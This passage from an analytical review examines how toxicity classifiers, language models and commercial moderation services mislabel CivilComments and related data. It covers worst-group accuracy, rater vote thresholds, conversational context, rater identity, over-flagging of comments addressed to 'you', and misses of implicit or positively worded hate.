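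If so, their test is easier. Suppose a classifier misses 40% of the toxic comments that mention Black people and wrongly flags 7% of the others. Its accuracy on all comments that mention Black people would be 82.6%, but its worst-group accuracy in the WILDS sense would be at most 60%. The Group DRO classifier in the identity table above would score about 75% if measured on eight groups. The model that Lees and colleagues tested would still be better, but by much less than a comparison with 56.0% suggests.

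### How a good group score can hide missed supportive comments

Splitting the comments that mention each identity by toxicity label separates over-flagging from under-flagging. It doesn't separate toxic comments that attack a group from those that support it, because the data has no label for the commenter's attitude toward the group. These invented figures cover 1,000 comments that mention gay people.

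| Comments | Number | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic, supportive | 290 | 284 | 98% |
| Non-toxic, other | 430 | 364 | 85% |
| Toxic, supportive | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Toxic, other | 250 | 205 | 82% |
| **All non-toxic** | 720 | 648 | 90% |
| **All toxic** | 280 | 211 | 75% |

The classifier misses 24 of the 30 supportive toxic comments, but someone using the WILDS groups would see only the last two rows. If the classifier did at least as well on every other identity, its worst-group accuracy would be 75%, higher than that of any classifier in WILDS.

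Classifying all 30 of those comments correctly would raise accuracy on the toxic group only from 75% to 84%. Group DRO might not fix the problem, because it would give more weight to all 280 toxic comments as a group, and the classifier could lower their average loss by catching more of the openly hostile ones.

The 90% for all non-toxic comments also hides how well the invented classifier does on harmless supportive ones.

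If people labelled the comments for attitude, researchers could divide the data by that too, but some of the groups would be small. The WILDS test data has 1,216 toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people, and about 130 of them would be supportive at the invented rate. That is fewer than the minimum of 500 comments per group that the benchmark's makers wanted, but plenty to distinguish an accuracy of 20% from one of 82%.

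### Comments with unusual combinations of identities

Accuracy on fixed groups also reveals little about how classifiers handle comments that mention several identities. The 24 identities labelled in CivilComments form 276 possible pairs, many of which have few comments. *Centering the Margins* (2023) dealt with this by looking for outliers, comments whose combination of identity labels is far from the usual ones.

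The researchers drew a sample of 20,589 comments from CivilComments and represented each by its identity labels. They then used the Local Outlier Factor algorithm to compare how close each comment was to its nearest neighbours with how close those neighbours were to their own. They treated the most isolated 5%, about 1,000 comments, as demographic outliers. They found text outliers in the same way, using embeddings of the wording instead of identity labels.

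Demographic outliers mentioned 3.7 identities on average, compared with 1.5 for other comments. They included more than half of the comments that mentioned Hinduism, bisexuality or physical disability. WILDS puts Hinduism under "other religions" and bisexuality under "LGBTQ" and has no group for physical disability.

The researchers then compared three classifiers' scores with the raters' scores using mean squared error, the average of the squared differences.

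| Score tested | Extra error on demographic outliers | Extra error on text outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, identity attack | 70.4% | 37.2% |
| Perspective, toxicity | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| ELECTRA, toxicity | 14.0% | 22.9% |
| RoBERTa, toxicity | −2.1% | 35.2% |

The largest figure for demographic outliers, 70.4%, is for Perspective's identity-attack score. For toxicity, Perspective's error was 35.6% higher on demographic outliers than on other comments, while RoBERTa did slightly better on the outliers. RoBERTa did worse on comments with unusual wording than on those with unusual combinations of identities.

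Squaring the errors also makes the percentage differences look larger. Perspective's mean squared error for identity attack was 0.049 on demographic outliers and 0.029 on other comments. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 0.22 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the difference may be due to how toxic the comments are. Demographic outliers had toxicity ratings 40% higher than other comments, and identity-attack ratings 86% higher. A classifier that gives most comments a low score will make small errors on harmless comments and larger errors on toxic ones, whichever identities they mention. Comparing outliers with other equally toxic comments would separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of being an outlier.

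The method also can't show whether the classifier over-flags or under-flags. If half the raters called a comment toxic, scores of 0.3 and 0.7 both give a squared error of 0.04, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier would flag the comment only if the score were 0.7.

The demographic version cannot single out supportive comments. It treats a comment that defends Hindus and one that abuses them as identical if both have the same identity labels. Text outliers could include unusual forms of support, but common ones would not stand out. The method's strength is finding combinations of identities that nobody had thought to check.

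### Asking a person about a suspected slice

A third approach starts with a suspicion about where a classifier fails. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-5, which wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and also gave a wrong answer about whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar. A person can confirm that these are the same kind of mistake, and a program can use that confirmation to look for more.

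The procedure starts with a few examples that people have marked as inside or outside the slice. A small program learns from them to predict membership. It then picks another example for a person to label, and learns from that label. The most effective strategies picked the examples the program was least certain about, since labels for easy cases add little.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Jigsaw's toxicity data. They represented each comment by the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, either directly or after a second program broke it down into simpler features. They seem to have used the dataset's existing labels in place of the person's answers.

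They report that the method does about as well with only 2% to 10% of the membership labels as with all of them. Results for a slice called "disagree" are more mixed.

| Representation of the comments | Program that predicts membership | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 (2%) |
| Direct | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 (about 28%) |
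| Simpler features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 (12%) |
| Simpler features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 (about 8%) |

The best result required the fewest labels but careful tuning. The support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, needed little tuning.

These accuracies measure how well the program recognises members of the slice, not how often a toxicity classifier misclassifies them. They are also hard to judge without knowing what share of comments the slice contains. If 80% of comments were outside it, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate.

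The program accurately recognised slices based on identity, such as "female" and "christian", after a few hundred answers, probably because such comments share obvious words. With fewer than 1,000 answers, it barely improved on "disagree" and "sad", which Zhang and colleagues call reaction-based slices. These appear to record how other readers responded to a comment rather than the writer's attitude toward a group. Attitude may be similarly hard to recognise, since people can express support in many different words.

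Even so, this approach suits supportive comments better than fixed groups or outliers do, because a person can define the slice by attitude. Checking the finding by Yu and colleagues requires a sample of supportive toxic comments chosen without the toxicity classifier's scores, and this approach could supply one.

The program would have to be quite accurate, because supportive toxic comments are probably rare. If 50 of 1,000 toxic comments were supportive, and the program classified 85% of both the supportive comments and the others correctly, it would pick out about 42 supportive comments and 143 others, so fewer than a quarter of its choices would be correct. People would still need to read all 185 before counting the classifier's misses. That is much less work than reading 1,000, but the count would leave out the seven or eight supportive comments the program failed to recognise, and those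 might be the ones whose support is hardest to detect.

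## How raters decide which comments count as toxic

Every miss rate so far is calculated as if the raters' labels were correct. Many of those labels are based on very few votes, so some apparent misses may be errors in the labels.

### Two votes out of four

A comment with four raters is labeled toxic if at least two of them call it toxic. In the reply threads that Yue studied, 66% of comments have four raters. When exactly two raters call such a comment toxic, it would be labeled non-toxic if either of them had answered differently.

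Suppose that 30% of all the people who might have rated a comment would call it toxic. Most people would pass it, so it ought to count as non-toxic. The chance that none of four randomly chosen raters objects is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³, or 41%. In the remaining 35% of cases at least two object, and the comment gets the toxic label. The same calculation for other comments and other numbers of raters gives these chances of a toxic label:

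| People who would call the comment toxic | Four raters | Six raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 35% | 26% | 15% |
| 40% | 52% | 46% | 37% |
| 60% | 82% | 82% | 83% |
| 70% | 92% | 93% | 95% |

Because a tie counts as toxic, mislabeling a comment as toxic is more likely than the reverse. With four raters, a comment that 40% of people object to is labeled toxic more than half the time, while one that 60% object to is labeled non-toxic just 18% of the time.

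The real labels are probably somewhat more reliable than the four-rater column suggests. Yue infers from the vote counts that a comment usually got more raters if its first four disagreed. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) reports that most comments have four or six raters, and that a large majority received only non-toxic votes. Many comments with four raters therefore probably drew no objections, so their labels are fairly safe. If two more people rated a comment whenever the first four disagreed, the comment that 30% of raters would call toxic would have a 26% chance of a toxic label.

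Even a small error rate matters when harmless comments are so common. Suppose that out of 1,000 comments, 900 would each offend 10% of people and 100 would each offend 60%. If four people rated each comment, about 47 of the first group and 82 of the second would be labeled toxic. A classifier that always matched what most people think would label those 47 non-toxic, so it would appear to miss 36% of the comments labeled toxic. With six raters per comment, it would appear to miss 15%.

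Raters disagree a lot about toxic comments. Yue picked one rater at random for each comment and compared that person's vote with the majority of the others. The single rater objected to 59.5% of the comments that the others called toxic and to 6.5% of the rest. Those rates imply that when one rater calls a comment toxic, most of the others agree only about four times in ten. One rater also misses about 40% of toxic comments. The classifier that Yu and colleagues trained missed a similar share, 39%, in a different selection from the archive. Its overall miss rate is therefore unremarkable, but the 75% it missed in its worst slice is well above both figures.

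In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) tested how many raters a comment needs. They had ten people rate each of 200 comments and checked how many ratings it took for the running average to come within 10% of the final average. Two ratings were enough for 37% of the comments, and five for 78%.

### Showing raters the comment being answered

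The original CivilComments raters saw each comment alone. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had new raters read 10,000 random comments from the dataset, each together with the comment it answered. The share of raters who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest.

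Yue later compared the two sets of labels for 9,903 of these replies. The original raters had called 7.2% of them toxic, while the raters who saw the context called 1.2% toxic.

Context may not account for all of the change, because the raters and the number of raters per comment also changed. The new raters came from seven English-speaking countries through the crowdsourcing platform Appen and had a record of high accuracy. Five of them rated each comment. Xenos and colleagues write that the original comments had ten raters each, but the vote counts in the archive show that most had four.

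The number of raters matters because a toxic label now took three votes out of five instead of two out of four. A comment that 10% of people object to has a 5.2% chance of getting at least two toxic votes from four raters, but only a 0.9% chance of getting at least three from five. The number of toxic labels could therefore have fallen sharply even if context had changed nobody's mind, although the drop would be smaller if split comments originally had extra raters.

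A mismatch between the two papers also suggests that they treat ties differently. Xenos and colleagues report that 94.7% of the toxic-or-not labels stayed the same, so 5.3% changed. But for the share of comments labelled toxic to fall from 7.2% to 1.2%, at least 6% of the labels must change. The most likely explanation is that Xenos and colleagues did not count ties as toxic, whereas Yue did.

The number of raters doesn't fully explain the drop in scores, though. Five people are slightly more likely than four to include at least one who objects, so chance alone should not have made scores fall so much more often than they rose. Either the context or the choice of raters made people more lenient. To tell which, the study would have needed the same new raters to judge some comments without context, but it compared their ratings only with the original labels.

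### When a defence looks like an attack

People who defend a group are often answering someone who has just criticised it, so the defence can look like an unprovoked insult when read on its own. In one exchange from Xenos and colleagues, a commenter complained that some people had ruined the environment in their own country and were coming "here" to do the same. The reply accused the commenter of "innate bigotry and racism". Of the original raters, who saw only the reply, 70% called it toxic, while none of the raters who saw both comments did.

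Another exchange was about whether a baker may turn away customers. One commenter argued that making a cake is artistry, unlike selling petrol. The reply asked sarcastically whether an attendant could also refuse to pump petrol for a gay man. The reply's score fell from 60% to zero.

Context can also make a comment seem more toxic. A long reply that cited a dictionary to argue against same-sex marriage went from a toxicity rating of zero to 60% once raters saw that it answered a defence of such marriages. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* concludes that a conversation's structure, polarity and topic influence how people label toxicity.

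The printed examples all have large changes in score, so they can't show how often raters misread a defence. Yue found that replies to toxic comments were 2.48 times as likely as other replies to be called toxic when raters saw the reply alone, and 3.36 times as likely when they also saw the comment it answered. This counts against the idea that context mainly excuses people who hit back, since in that case the ratio should have fallen.

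That comparison is imprecise because only about 120 replies were toxic in context. It may also leave out the most relevant cases. The complaint about the environment is hostile but contains no insult or swearing, so a remark like that may well count as non-toxic.

Raters take longer when they also read the earlier comment, so it would help to know which replies need it. Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict, from the reply alone, how much context would change the reply's toxicity score. Of 250 comments picked using the model, 39.6% were sensitive to context, compared with 17.2% of 250 random comments. Anyone rechecking the labels in CivilComments could start with comments chosen this way.

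### Who the raters are

The CivilComments files record how many people rated each comment, but not who they were. Most of the evidence that it matters who rates a comment comes from other sites. Kumar and colleagues paid 17,280 people in the United States to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, without seeing the conversation around it. All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments, though the researchers had deliberately included many borderline ones.

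With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic. The figure was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic comments and 1.13 for racial and ethnic minorities. It was highest, at 1.84, for people who said religion was very important to them, so groups that people don't usually think of as targets can also apply a stricter standard.

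If an odds ratio of 1.64 held for a comment that other raters had a 30% chance of calling toxic, LGBTQ+ raters would have about a 41% chance of doing so. The chance that at least two of four raters call it toxic would be 55% for LGBTQ+ raters and 35% for the others, so four LGBTQ+ raters would probably label the comment toxic and four others probably would not.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used the same ratings to estimate who benefits when different people moderate. Participants had also said whether each comment should be removed. In each run of a simulation, the researchers randomly drew a team of 20 participants with a chosen mix of identities. For each comment rated by anyone on the team, they randomly picked one member who had rated it and followed that person's answer about removal. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group was removed.

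The analysis used four mixes of people. One matched the US population, two matched users of the survey platform Prolific with and without moderating experience, and one matched the published gender, age and education of Reddit moderators. In all four, moderation removed between 9.3% and 11.4% of the toxicity that lesbian, gay and bisexual people perceived, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. Among racial groups, Black participants had the smallest share of perceived toxicity removed, between 10.6% and 13.5%.

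A moderation team that mirrored the population did not close these gaps. Lesbian, gay and bisexual people did better than others only when they made up more than about 40% of the team. When the simulation required a majority of five moderators to remove a comment, that threshold rose to about 70%, and Black people had to make up about 60% of the team to match white people. Requiring a majority makes it harder for a minority's objections to count, and CivilComments labels also depend on a set share of the votes.

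The difference in protection comes largely from which comments people object to. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants wanted to remove about 33% of comments and other participants about 31%, a much smaller gap than the one in protection. A team can remove roughly the right number of comments and still leave up many that bother a particular group.

The size of the gaps is less certain. Only about five people rated each comment, so the person who decides whether to remove it may also be the only gay person who rated its toxicity. Unless the calculation leaves out that person's rating, part of the benefit of having moderators from one's own group would come from comparing a person's decision with their own rating. The participants were ordinary survey-takers with no site rules to apply, and Chen and Lee do not present the results as estimates for any real platform. Chen and Lee also reused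 the ratings from Kumar and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

### Attacks that Perspective scored low

Kumar and colleagues also compared their participants' ratings with Perspective's scores. They took the 100 comments that Perspective had scored furthest below the participants' ratings, and two people sorted them by theme. Attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people made up 39%, political messages 17%, adult content 11% and threats 9%. These were the 100 most extreme disagreements, so identity attacks may make up a different share of all the comments Perspective missed.

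Support for a minority group was not one of the themes, although 18% of the comments were categorized as "other". This is weak evidence that praise is not a common reason for misses, at least in Perspective and on those sites. Still, some of the printed examples resemble comments discussed earlier. One identity attack uses the language of anti-racism and proposes to fight racism "by only targeting white people" and letting others get away with crimes. A political example calls members of a party clowns, much like the blunt insults in the slice that Yu and colleagues found.

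The researchers did the same with 100 comments that Perspective had scored too high. Of these, 82% contained profanity that participants did not mind. Perspective seems to have relied too much on swear words and too little on what a comment said about people.

### Doubtful misses and unlabelled harm

The toxic labels in the slice Yu and colleagues found are probably less reliable than toxic labels in general, because a search for comments that are labelled toxic but that the classifier confidently rates as non-toxic tends to pick up wrongly labelled comments.

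Relabelling cut the share of comments marked toxic from 7.2% to 1.2%, so at most one toxic label in six survived. At that rate, only about 107 of the roughly 640 toxic entries in the slice would still be labelled toxic. The classifier flagged about 160 of the 640, so it could in principle have caught all 107. This is an extreme case, since the stricter voting rule probably explains part of the fall and some of the comments may not be replies. Still, the 75% miss rate could change a great deal if new raters read those comments in context.

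The opposite problem occurs when raters don't label a harmful comment toxic. Suppose that 60% of gay readers would call a comment toxic but only 15% of other readers would, and that 5% of raters are gay. A random rater would then have about a 17% chance of calling it toxic, and four random raters would give it the toxic label only 14% of the time. Four gay raters would do so 82% of the time. The comment would therefore usually count as harmless, and a classifier that passes it would be scored as correct. Neither a count of missed toxic comments nor a search for slices of them would include it.

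Adding raters from the same pool would make this worse. With ten raters, the chance of a toxic label would fall from 14% to about 2%, because a larger sample reflects the majority's opinion more faithfully. More votes reduce random errors, but they don't make the label reflect a group's objections when most raters don't share them.

The archive's only other record of what people objected to is the Civil Comments platform's own moderation decisions. Yue found that the platform had rejected 4.4% of the comments that raters called non-toxic. That is about 51,000 comments in the threads studied, compared with about 95,000 labeled toxic. Some of the rejected comments may be abuse that the raters missed, but the platform could have rejected others for unrelated reasons, such as being off topic.

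A more direct approach is to have members of the groups concerned rate the comments. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues had Black and LGBTQ raters relabel comments from CivilComments. Relabelling all two million comments this way would be expensive, so a site would probably have to combine a small set of better labels with the existing ones.

Nanda and colleagues tested a version of that plan. They kept the human labels for 46,232 comments and replaced the labels for 878,620 others with a less accurate classifier's guesses, which were more biased. Training on everything and then again on the human labels alone worked best, raising the AUC from about 94.2% to 94.9%. But with every training method, harmless comments that mentioned a group still scored higher than other harmless comments about 68% of the time. They treated the original raters' labels as correct, so the experiment can't show how much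 a classifier would gain from correcting the raters' mistakes.

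## Language models and commercial services as moderators

Perspective, the service behind much of the evidence on over-flagging, closes on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and won't help users move to another service. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to Hartmann and colleagues, and the New York Times was among its users, so many sites will need a replacement. They can buy another moderation service or ask a general-purpose language model to judge each comment. In published tests, most of these alternatives flag a lot of harmless comments, and language models do so partly for a new reason.

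### Haiku's labels against the raters'

Yue and Vance gave two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the same question and definitions of "toxic" and "very toxic" that the CivilComments raters were given. Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from reply threads, and Sonnet labelled a sample of about 60,000.

Haiku labeled 22.3% of the comments toxic, about three times the 7.6% that the raters did. It flagged 65.1% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 18.8% of the others. Per 1,000 comments, that is about 49 correct flags, 27 misses and 174 wrong flags, so nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by the raters' standard. Sonnet flagged more of the toxic comments (74.5%) but also more of the non-toxic ones (23.2%).

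A model that answers in words has no threshold to adjust. If a site acted only on Haiku's "very toxic" answers, it would catch 6.1% of the toxic comments. So Yue and Vance also asked both models for a rating from 0 to 100, and flagged as many of the highest-rated comments as the raters had called toxic. They did the same with the scores of smaller classifiers and of language models that anyone can download. Some of the results are below. The figures for Claude and Llama come from the smaller sample.

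| System | Trained on CivilComments labels | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-unbiased | At least partly | 73.2% | 2.2% |
| RoBERTa classifier | At least partly | 73.1% | 2.2% |
| DistilBERT classifier | At least partly | 62.7% | 3.1% |
| Detoxify | No | 54.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 36.6% | 5.2% |
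| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 35.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 27.5% | 5.8% |

At its usual threshold of 0.6, Detoxify-unbiased caught 69.5% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the non-toxic ones. The RoBERTa classifier, at 0.5, caught 76.2% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

The top three classifiers had a large advantage because they had probably been trained on many of the same comments and their labels. Yue and Vance took the comments from the archive's main training file. Detoxify is a fairer comparison because it was trained on other data that Jigsaw released, and it still caught far more toxic comments than either Claude model. A small model trained on similar labels seems to predict what these particular raters objected to better than a much larger model given only a definition.

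### Comments that say "you"

Many of the non-toxic comments that Haiku flags are addressed to another reader. The table shows how often each labeller flagged non-toxic comments, grouped by how many times the comment used "you", "your" or a similar word.

| Labeller | No such word | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
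| One rater, judged against the others | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The pattern also appears among comments of similar length, so length doesn't explain it. Another possible explanation is that people who keep saying "you" are ruder. To test this, Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" or "them" in all 24,116 comments in the smaller sample that contained the word, then had both models label those comments again.

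Changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's rate of wrongful flags from 18.8% to 15.8% across the whole sample, and by 13 percentage points among harmless comments that had contained three of the replaced words. In clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, changing "they" to "you" raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. So the word "you" makes a flag more likely, but it isn't the main cause of the over-flagging, since the 15.8% rate that remained after the first edit is still more than twice a single rater's 6.5%.

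Some of these "wrongful" flags look right. In one of Yue and Vance's examples, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which is plainly an insult even though no rater called it toxic. Yue and Vance reply that the effect is just as strong among comments that received no votes for toxicity or for any narrower category, such as insult. That isn't conclusive, because most comments had four raters, who can all overlook the same insult. The edits are better evidence, because Haiku flagged "You're lecturing a fence post" but not "They're lecturing a fence post", which is about as rude.

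Sites can't easily fix the problem with instructions. Haiku falsely rated comments as more toxic deeper in a thread, and this error grew when Yue and Vance told the model that addressing someone is not toxic in itself. It grew further when they let the model reason at length before answering. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to also made the error worse, although human raters became more lenient when they saw that comment.

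This tendency probably affects supportive comments in two ways. People who defend a group are often replying to someone, so their harmless comments are likely to contain "you" and be wrongly flagged. But the word also helps Haiku catch real insults. In a separate set of toxic comments containing "you", Haiku flagged 74.0% as written and 65.1% after the edit. It flagged 63.1% of toxic comments that contained "they" but not "you".

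Haiku may therefore catch "Gay couples make fine parents, you buffoon" more reliably than "Gay couples make fine parents, and the mayor is a buffoon." Several of the published comments from the slice that Yu and colleagues found resemble the second example, insulting a politician or someone else who is absent. The difference in reliability is modest, and nobody has tested it on supportive comments.

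### Wrongful flags without an offensive word

In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models over-flag because they react to swear words and slurs. They used 30,000 harmless comments from CivilComments and about 48,000 harmless texts from two other datasets. A small language model sorted the texts by whether they contained offensive terms. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether each one was toxic.

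GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the comments with offensive terms than of those without, but about half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained none. The result held when the researchers asked it for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a yes or no.

Comments without offensive terms outnumbered those with them by more than five to one. If half of the wrongful flags fell on comments without such terms, a harmless comment with an offensive term was still about five times as likely to be flagged as one without. Offensive terms therefore strongly affect GPT-4o's decisions, but a filter that corrected for them would leave about half of the wrongful flags in place.

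The researchers also compared eleven models on the CivilComments sample. All of them wrongly flagged comments with offensive terms more often than comments without them. Commercial models wrongly flagged fewer comments than downloadable ones, and within each kind, larger models wrongly flagged fewer than smaller ones. These models are now old, so the rates themselves are weak evidence of how current systems perform.

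Addressing someone as "you" may be part of the explanation here too. The printed examples of harmless comments that GPT models labeled toxic include "Yes you are.", "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school." All three contain "you", although the last two could also be taken as rude.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models wrongly flag comments because of the subjects they associate with them. For each of three models, they collected up to 5,000 comments that it had wrongly flagged, all shorter than ten words and without offensive terms. They asked that model to describe who had probably written each comment and in what situation. Then they used embeddings to check whether a topic such as politics was closer to the imagined situation than to the original comment. A topic's index is the share of cases in which it was closer to the situation minus the share in which it was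 further away. If politics was closer in 70% of cases and further away in 30%, its index would be 0.4.

A model asked to imagine a situation will always add something, so the researchers took the index for wrongly flagged comments and subtracted the index for harmless comments that the model had passed. The difference was largest for debate, conspiracy and politics. It was negative for education, which was less prominent in the situations imagined for wrongly flagged comments than in those imagined for passed ones.

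The results for identity groups are weaker. In wrongly flagged comments, all three models were more likely to bring in women than men, and Republicans than Democrats, while racial topics became slightly less prominent. These indices alone don't show that bringing in a woman makes a flag more likely. The imagined situation is also text the model wrote when asked, and it may have played no part in the original decision. A further experiment partly answers this objection by showing that a short topic cue placed before comments changed the rate of wrongful flags.

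If political subjects make a language model more likely to flag a comment, it should flag comments that defend a minority more often, since many of them are political. Yu and colleagues inferred the reverse about their BERT classifier. That classifier learned from the CivilComments labels, where political argument is common and mostly labelled harmless, while a general-purpose model has learned associations from many other sources.

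### Five services on plain and subtle abuse

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services in 2024. Besides the template sentences described earlier, they used several sets of labelled texts. The table shows results for 50,000 comments from CivilComments and about 7,800 sentences from ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset in which much of the hate is implicit. One sentence, for example, ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming any race.

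| Service | CivilComments: wrongly flagged | CivilComments: missed | ToxiGen: wrongly flagged | ToxiGen: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

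The miss rate given for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the sentences were hateful, and the paper gives the service's accuracy as 70.3%, which implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Four of the five services missed a much larger share of the toxic text in ToxiGen than in CivilComments, and the fifth, OpenAI's, probably did too. Google's service caught nearly all the toxic comments in CivilComments, the most of any service, but only by also flagging more than half of the harmless ones.

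The CivilComments figures overstate how well the services perform. For these overall tests, Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments on which all raters had agreed. Raters tend to disagree about comments that praise a group and mildly insult someone else, so this filter would have removed many supportive toxic comments. Perspective may also have trained on some of the test comments, because Jigsaw published the data. And half of the test comments were toxic, compared with 8% in the archive. At the archive's rate, Amazon's service would flag about 74 comments correctly and 69 wrongly per 1,000.

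Perspective's poor result on ToxiGen is partly due to the choice of threshold. The AUC was 0.83, so a hateful sentence usually scored higher than a harmless one, but most hateful sentences still fell below the threshold, as did nearly all the harmless ones. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful sentences. It could also catch many more toxic comments that support a group, if they score a little higher than harmless supportive comments.

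The services also did better for some groups than for others. On CivilComments, three of the five services had their lowest AUC on comments about LGBTQIA+ people: 0.72 for OpenAI, 0.85 for Amazon and 0.86 for Perspective. These are pinned AUCs, but Hartmann and colleagues removed most of the problem with that measure by balancing each group's comments.

On ToxiGen, Microsoft's AUC for sentences about LGBTQIA+ people was 0.49, no better than guessing, while OpenAI's stayed between 0.82 and 0.93 for all eight groups. Most services often missed hate against disabled people. But Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless.

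### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and kind words

Two of the researchers read 928 texts that the services had wrongly flagged and 1,086 that they had missed, to find out what kinds of text caused errors. They sorted the errors into categories, many of them from HateCheck, the set of short test sentences on which Perspective wrongly flagged many positive statements about groups. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck from earlier research and interviews with civil-society groups, because a single accuracy figure on ordinary test data hides specific weaknesses. Each of its 29 tests checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

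HateCheck pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that use many of the same words. A program that has learned only which words are suspicious will misclassify one or the other. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages. It left out slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English ones.

Here is how often four of the categories came up when Hartmann and colleagues sorted the errors.

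| Category | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrongful flags: replies that oppose hate | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Share of wrongful flags: reclaimed slurs | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Share of misses: implicit hate | 23% | 19% | 24% | 28% | 24% |
| Share of misses: hate in positive words | 4% | 6% | 9% | 8% | 8% |

These are shares of each service's errors, so they don't show how often a service flags a reclaimed slur, and Perspective's 0% doesn't prove that it handles them well. 23% of Perspective's wrongful flags were for other slurs used without hate. The labels are also uncertain, because the two readers thought that between 7% and 12% of each service's misses weren't hateful.

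Of all this work, the result in the last row comes closest to the finding about supportive comments. Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, which blanks out words in different combinations to estimate how much each one raised or lowered the score. In hateful sentences that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score most. For Perspective, these words included "protect", "greatest" and, in another dataset, "rights".

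Positive words may well help some hostile sentences get past commercial services, but the evidence is limited because the researchers analyzed only errors. Something in a missed hateful sentence must have kept its score down, and pleasant words are an obvious candidate. The analysis can't show how often the same words appear in hateful sentences that the service caught. Some of the other top "words" were fragments such as "sau" and "ple", which suggests a fair amount of noise. The hateful sentences that the services missed are also hostile to the group they mention, while the comments that Yu and colleagues described are friendly to it.

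Other audits look only at harmless speech. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective and four services meant for or based on generative AI: OpenAI's and Google's moderation services, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt. Their seven datasets included 445,293 CivilComments comments with identity labels, along with summaries of films and television episodes.

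Their measure divides a service's rate of wrongful flags for one group by its rate for the whole dataset. If a service wrongly flags 6% of harmless texts about disability and 4% of all harmless texts, the ratio is 1.5. They found higher than average rates of wrongful flags for seven of the nine groups, all except straight people and Christians, with slight variation between services. Men and white people were among the seven, so the problem isn't confined to minorities.

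The reasons for flagging followed stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about religions other than Christianity as hateful. Toxicity scores alone would not have shown these differences. A site that switches off the self-harm category might remove many wrongful flags on comments about disability but none on comments about Muslims.

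This audit is designed not to count toxic comments that a service fails to flag, so a service could miss every toxic comment that speaks well of a minority group without lowering its score.

Switching moderation services may also change which groups are affected. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a test in which Fasching and Lelkes gave seven moderation systems the same artificial sentences, each combining "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase. The systems' results were more consistent with each other for sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than for those about education, interests or class, and they varied widely for sentences about Christians. All of the test sentences attack a group, so the test doesn't show how the systems handle toxic comments that support one.

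### Toxic but not hateful

None of these studies reports what share of toxic comments that support minority groups a language model or commercial service misses. Two papers on automated moderation and community language, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), concern reclaimed slurs. When a gay writer uses such a word with affection, the comment is usually harmless, so the main risk is that moderation systems will wrongly flag it.

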